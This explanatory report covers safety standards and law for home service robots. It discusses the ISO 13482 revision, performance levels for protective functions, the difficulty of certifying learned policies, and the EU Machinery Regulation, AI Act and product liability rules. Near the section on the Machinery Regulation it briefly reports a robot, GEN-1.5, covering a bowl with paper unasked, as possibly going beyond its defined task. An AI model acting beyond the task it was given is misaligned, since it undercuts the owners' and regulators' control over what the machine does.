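ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the second edition, widens the scope to service robots in general, including stationary, mobile and wearable robots in personal and professional use. The same rules would therefore apply to a robot folding laundry in a flat and one doing it in a hotel. The draft applies to a robot with several uses if at least one of them is in scope, which suits general-purpose machines. The committee added clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and using lifts, and removed those on carrying people. The draft is narrower in one respect, because its scope is "limited primarily to human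 safety", while the 2014 edition also includes pets and property where appropriate.

ISO registered the final draft of the new edition of ISO 13482 in July 2025, according to its *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. The vote on a final draft normally takes eight weeks, but in June 2026 ISO still listed the draft as in the approval phase. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that the new edition was at the last stage of approval but not yet published. The 2014 edition remains current until then.

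### One hazard from start to finish

Suppose a robot is clearing a table while a two-year-old stands beside it, and its arm has to reach past the child for a cup. The draft deals with such hazards through *functional safety*, the engineering of protective functions so that they work with a stated and very low probability of failure. It adopts the approach of two general machinery standards, one of which, ISO 13849-1, asks three questions:

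- **How severe is the injury?** The choice is between injuries that normally heal and those that are permanent or fatal. A hard, fast arm could seriously injure a toddler's head, so the answer is "serious".
- **How often is somebody exposed?** More than once every 15 minutes counts as frequent. A toddler at the family table is exposed frequently.
- **Can the person avoid it?** An adult might step back. A toddler probably won't.

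The answers determine the *performance level* that the protective function must reach, from a to e. Each level limits how often the function may fail dangerously, that is, stop protecting people.

| Level | Answers that lead to it | Dangerous failures, fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| a | Minor injury, rare exposure, avoidable | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| b | Minor injury, and either frequent exposure or hard to avoid | 1 in 100,000 hours |
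| c | Minor injury, frequent and hard to avoid; or serious injury, rare and avoidable | 1 in 330,000 hours |
| d | Serious injury, and either frequent exposure or hard to avoid | 1 in 1 million hours |
| e | Serious injury, frequent exposure, hard to avoid | 1 in 10 million hours |

The reach past the child therefore requires level e. The protective function might be to keep the robot's hand below 0.25 metres per second whenever a person is within reach. A dangerous failure of this function would injure the child only if the arm also swung at them while the function was out of order. If a million homes each ran a robot for two hours a day, level e would allow about one dangerous failure every five days across all of them, compared with two a day at level d.

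The function needs a sensor to detect the child, a computer to decide and a circuit to slow the motors. If any of them fails, the function fails, so the engineers add up the failure rates. With made-up but plausible figures per hour:

0.0000003 (sensor) + 0.00000002 (computer) + 0.00000003 (motor circuit) = 0.00000035

That is one failure in about 2.9 million hours, which meets level d but not level e. The computer and the motor circuit would each meet level e alone, so the sensor is what keeps the system from reaching it. The laser scanners that factories use to detect people are typically rated at level d. Most also scan only a flat slice of the room near the floor, so they would miss a child kneeling on a chair and leaning across the table.

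The sensor also has to detect people early enough. ISO 13855, which the draft cites, sets the minimum distance:

S = K × T + C

- S is the distance at which the sensor must detect the person.
- K is the person's speed, which the standard takes as 1.6 metres a second for walking.
- T is the time from detection until the dangerous movement has stopped.
- C is an allowance for how far the person can reach before the sensor notices.

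If T is half a second, S is 0.8 metres plus C for someone moving at 1.6 metres a second. For a child running at 3 metres a second, S is 1.5 metres plus C, and in a small kitchen somebody would almost always be that close. The draft warns designers to check whether figures like 1.6 metres a second suit the people who will use the robot, especially children and elderly people.

Starting with the arm's design would make all this easier. If the arm is so light and its motors so weak that the worst blow leaves only a bruise, the injury is minor and the required level drops from e to c. A speed limit in software doesn't lower the level, because the blow would be serious if the limit failed. The limit itself would therefore have to meet level e.

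### Why a learned policy doesn't fit

Functional safety deals with two causes of failure. Parts such as relays and sensors wear out or break at random, and engineers know roughly how often from experience with thousands of them. People also make mistakes in the design or the code. Engineers limit these mistakes by writing an exact specification and checking that each requirement in it has been built and tested.

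A learned policy has no such specification. Nobody wrote down what π0.5 should do for every arrangement of dishes, and the demonstrations only show what operators did in the homes where they were recorded. If the policy mistakes a child's sleeve for a tea towel, the cause is neither a worn part nor a programming error. Its error rate can also vary from home to home, whereas a relay fails about as often in one kitchen as in another.

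Testing could in principle provide the missing failure rate. By the rule of three, though, every new version of the policy would have to run for 30 million hours without a dangerous failure to demonstrate level e.

The draft's clause on hazards from autonomous decisions and actions takes up about one page, while the annex on the performance of protective functions takes up 17. Page counts are a crude measure, but the difference fits engineers' experience. They have decades of practice in making a stop function dependable, and very little in showing that a learned policy will make a good decision.

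### Certifying the layer around the policy

The usual answer is to leave the policy uncertified and certify only a simple protective layer between it and the motors, such as an independent safety controller. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* argues for standards that cover this combination of "intelligent perception with a deterministic safety kernel". (*Deterministic* means that the same input always produces the same output.)

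A protective layer works well for blows and squeezes, but its limits must be safe for the worst movement the motors can make, however rarely the policy commands it. Raising a policy's success rate from 90% to 99% therefore doesn't allow the robot to move any faster near a child.

The layer can't prevent harm that involves little force, such as poisoning from bleach in a drinking glass. The manufacturer can bar the robot from handling cleaning products, which works only if the robot recognises them reliably, or put a warning in the manual. For these hazards, the warning tends to be the main protection, although it is the weakest measure and should come last.

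Designers also have a good reason to put machine learning inside the layer, because a camera with a learned person detector can find the child on the chair whom a laser scanner misses. But the manufacturer must then show how often the detector fails.

### Lee's objection: people and robots change each other

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision avoids the hardest problem. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that safety depends on people as well as the robot, because the robot changes what people do, which in turn changes what the robot senses and does next.

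For example, an elderly man might get used to steadying himself on a robot's arm as he stands up. One day the robot moves off to fetch a cup just as he reaches for its arm, and he falls, even though the arm stays within its speed and force limits and doesn't touch him. Testing the robot by itself wouldn't reveal this hazard, because the hazard didn't exist until he formed the habit.

Lee accepts that ISO 13482 and its guidance recognise hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong decisions, but objects that they don't set binding criteria and test methods for hazards that arise between people and robots. Narrowing the conditions of use, as a factory would, doesn't solve the problem, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home. A robot that is safe only around healthy adults in tidy rooms is poorly suited to home use.

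Lee also asks whose behaviour the standard should treat as normal. A committee that tests with a brisk adult walk has in effect chosen not to test for people who shuffle or use a stick, whether or not it discussed them. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, but Lee says the working groups don't systematically include them.

The 2024 draft of the proposed update has performance requirements for protective functions, verification clauses for most hazards and an example of how to evaluate braking distance. IEEE Spectrum's introduction goes further than Lee and says the update sets no limits and proposes no test methods, which is too strong as a description of the whole document. Lee's complaint about enforcement is also partly misdirected, since ISO can't fine anyone and enforcement is up to governments.

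A committee could write a test in which people with different gaits lean on the robot, step in front of it or hand it things, but the committee would need research to set the pass mark. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of which dealt with physical safety. Fewer looked at standards or social and ethical questions.

### Standards for balancing robots and for robots in general

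Most robot standards are written for machines that stay upright when their power is off. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather's 2025 slides, states that no current standard fully covers the risks of dynamic balance. The IEEE study group that Prather and Keller describe proposed that ASTM write test methods, IEEE define performance measures, and ISO set safety thresholds.

ISO is developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that balance themselves ("actively controlled stability"), including two-legged ones. According to a guide summarised by Le Fil Robotique, this is the text most likely to apply to a humanoid walking in a factory. As of September 2026, it had no publication date. The guide covers five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots, none of which had been published.

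Even a finished ISO 25785-1 wouldn't settle how a humanoid should behave in a home, because it is for industrial use. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. This is a sensible way to reduce the danger of a fall in a warehouse where people seldom walk past, but in a family kitchen the robot would have to kneel for most of the day because people are so often nearby.

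ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* outlines another project, ISO 25874, which would set requirements common to industrial and service robots. The two types differ in who may be present, since industrial robots work where the public is kept out or restricted, while people of any age or ability may use service robots. ISO 25874 was a working draft in April 2026, so publication is probably years away.

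ISO 13482 takes precedence where it differs from a general standard such as ISO 25874. Common rules would still help with robots that do both kinds of work, such as one that packs boxes by day and tidies a shop floor among customers in the evening. The project excludes hazards from dangerous loads, such as acids and bases. Read literally, that exclusion covers many household cleaning products.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

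ISO standards are voluntary. The relevant EU law is the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It sets broad health and safety requirements, and manufacturers must show that a machine meets them before putting it on the market.

A *harmonised standard* makes this much easier. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a machine built to it meets the requirements that the standard covers (a *presumption of conformity*). Manufacturers don't have to follow the standard, but those that don't must show in some other way that their machines are safe. The draft of the new ISO 13482 has an annex matching its clauses to the Regulation's requirements, to prepare it for use as a harmonised standard. If the standard leaves out the hazards that Lee says it does, the presumption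 won't cover them.

For most machines, the manufacturer does the assessment itself. Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions, which include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. For these components, a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the task, must take part in the assessment, even if the manufacturer has followed a harmonised standard. If such a system is built into a machine instead of being sold separately, this requirement applies only to that system.

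| Protective function for the reach past the child | Does a notified body have to assess it? |
|---|---|
| Weak motors and a conventional speed limit, with a learned policy choosing the movements | No |
| A learned person detector triggers the slowdown and keeps learning after sale | Yes |
| A learned person detector triggers the slowdown, but its software is fixed at sale | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep changing after sale, or any behaviour that came from training. The narrower reading would exclude most detectors, because they are fixed between updates.

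Either way, a manufacturer can avoid the outside assessment by keeping machine learning out of the protective functions, even if the robot's policy relies heavily on it. It is reasonable to focus scrutiny on functions whose failure would leave someone unprotected. But the rule may discourage companies from using a learned detector that would protect the child better than a conventional sensor.

Some obligations still apply to the policy. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover the whole robot, including foreseeable changes in self-evolving behaviour. The control system of a machine with such behaviour must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space. This rule suits a robot arm in a workshop, but it is hard to apply to a robot sold on its ability to do almost any chore. GEN-1.5 sometimes put a sheet of paper back over a bowl without being asked, which might well count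 as going beyond its task.

Some home robots may fall outside the Regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use that are subject to the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A company could argue that a laundry robot with Wi-Fi is an appliance, like a washing machine. That argument would be harder to make for a humanoid that also answers the door and looks after the dog.

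### Updates after the sale

Under the Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A physical or digital change counts as substantial if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine needs new protective measures as a result.

If the manufacturer planned for updates from the start, a retrained policy will often not count as a substantial modification. The manufacturer must still make sure that the robots it continues to sell meet the requirements. If a notified body has approved the design, the manufacturer must tell that body about changes that could affect safety. But a shop that loads its own policy onto somebody else's robot may legally become the manufacturer if the policy moves the arm in ways that the original protective layer can't handle.

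The Regulation also requires that the machine be able to log which versions of its safety software were loaded after sale, for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines must keep data on their software's safety-related decisions for a year. The purpose of these logs is to show the authorities that the machine complies, so the requirement doesn't give an injured person a right to see them.

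### The link to the AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU's AI Act has strict rules for *high-risk* systems, including some AI in products. These rules would originally have applied directly to machinery, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

The official text from the Council of the EU (2026) moves the Machinery Regulation to a list of laws that incorporate the AI requirements into their own rules. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, logs and the reporting of serious incidents. Until the machinery rules have their own harmonised standards for AI,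 a manufacturer can follow those written for the AI Act and get the same presumption of conformity.

The change was contentious. KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change was introduced at short notice. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a "two-year limbo" and object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. They give the example of a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, and that leaves no record of why.

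They are right that standards can't fill a gap in the law. But machinery would have had to wait until 2 August 2028 even without the move to the Machinery Regulation, because the same reform postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in products to that date. The move therefore isn't the main cause of the wait. It does change who writes the final requirements and where, and EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on their content.

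For home robots, the more important question is which AI counts as high-risk. The amended AI Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people. A policy controlling a robot that carries knives could easily meet the second condition. But a component is high-risk only if the product also requires a third-party assessment, and a robot with a conventional protective layer doesn't appear to require one. The policy would then probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even after 2028.

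### Who pays when a robot hurts someone

Separately from the safety law that governs what a company may sell, liability law determines who pays if a product injures someone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products. Under the new directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

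The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. If a company's robots depend on another company's model, as those of Physical Intelligence's customers do, an injured person may be able to claim against both companies. A court judging whether a robot was defective must consider the robot's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

Suppose an update makes a robot's arm move faster, and the arm later breaks a child's wrist. Under the old rules, the manufacturer could try to avoid liability by showing that the defect didn't exist when it sold the robot. Under the new rules, it can't use this defence if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

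The parents would still struggle to find a defect among 3 billion parameters, but the directive makes proof easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It presumes a defect if the company refuses, or if the robot didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the parents may need to show only that a defect is likely.

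Manufacturers can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. It could matter a lot for learned policies, because a company might argue that no existing method could have predicted what its policy would do. The test is what knowledge existed anywhere, so it wouldn't be enough that the company's own trials had missed the fault.

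The directive is poorly suited to robots that people steer. If a remote operator knocks over a kettle, the robot may have worked perfectly. The family's claim would then probably fall under ordinary negligence law, and they would have to prove that somebody was careless. To know which law applies, they would first have to find out whether a person or the policy was controlling the robot when it hit the kettle.

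### The United States and China

In the United States, no agency approves a home robot before it goes on sale. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it within 24 hours, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall. Injured people can also sue under state law. Regulators and courts act mostly after something has gone wrong, so companies can sell sooner, but early customers may be the ones who discover defects.

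Voluntary standards fill some of the gap. UL 3300 covers consumer and service robots, and a manufacturer can pay a laboratory to certify a robot to it. No federal law requires this certification for a home robot, though retailers and insurers may require it. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports a new standard on how companies should operate industrial mobile robots day to day, but it doesn't apply to homes.

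Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, wants the United States to keep relying on voluntary, industry-led standards instead of binding rules. As Le Fil Robotique points out, Agility has a commercial interest in the outcome. The argument still has some force, because a law written now would have to set limits that the standards committees haven't managed to agree on.

China has taken a more centralized approach. In early 2026, a committee under its industry ministry published a framework for humanoid robot standards, with a part on safety and ethics. Such a framework mainly sets out which standards to write, so it doesn't yet give manufacturers a test to pass.

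Companies are already selling humanoids to Chinese households. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports more than 13,000 advance orders for UBTech's U1 series of companion robots, which includes two models for homes and individuals. In July 2026, days after the launch, two industry bodies issued an initiative calling for the orderly development of such robots and urging companies to practise "technology for good", a principle that is considerably harder to test than a physical property such as arm speed.
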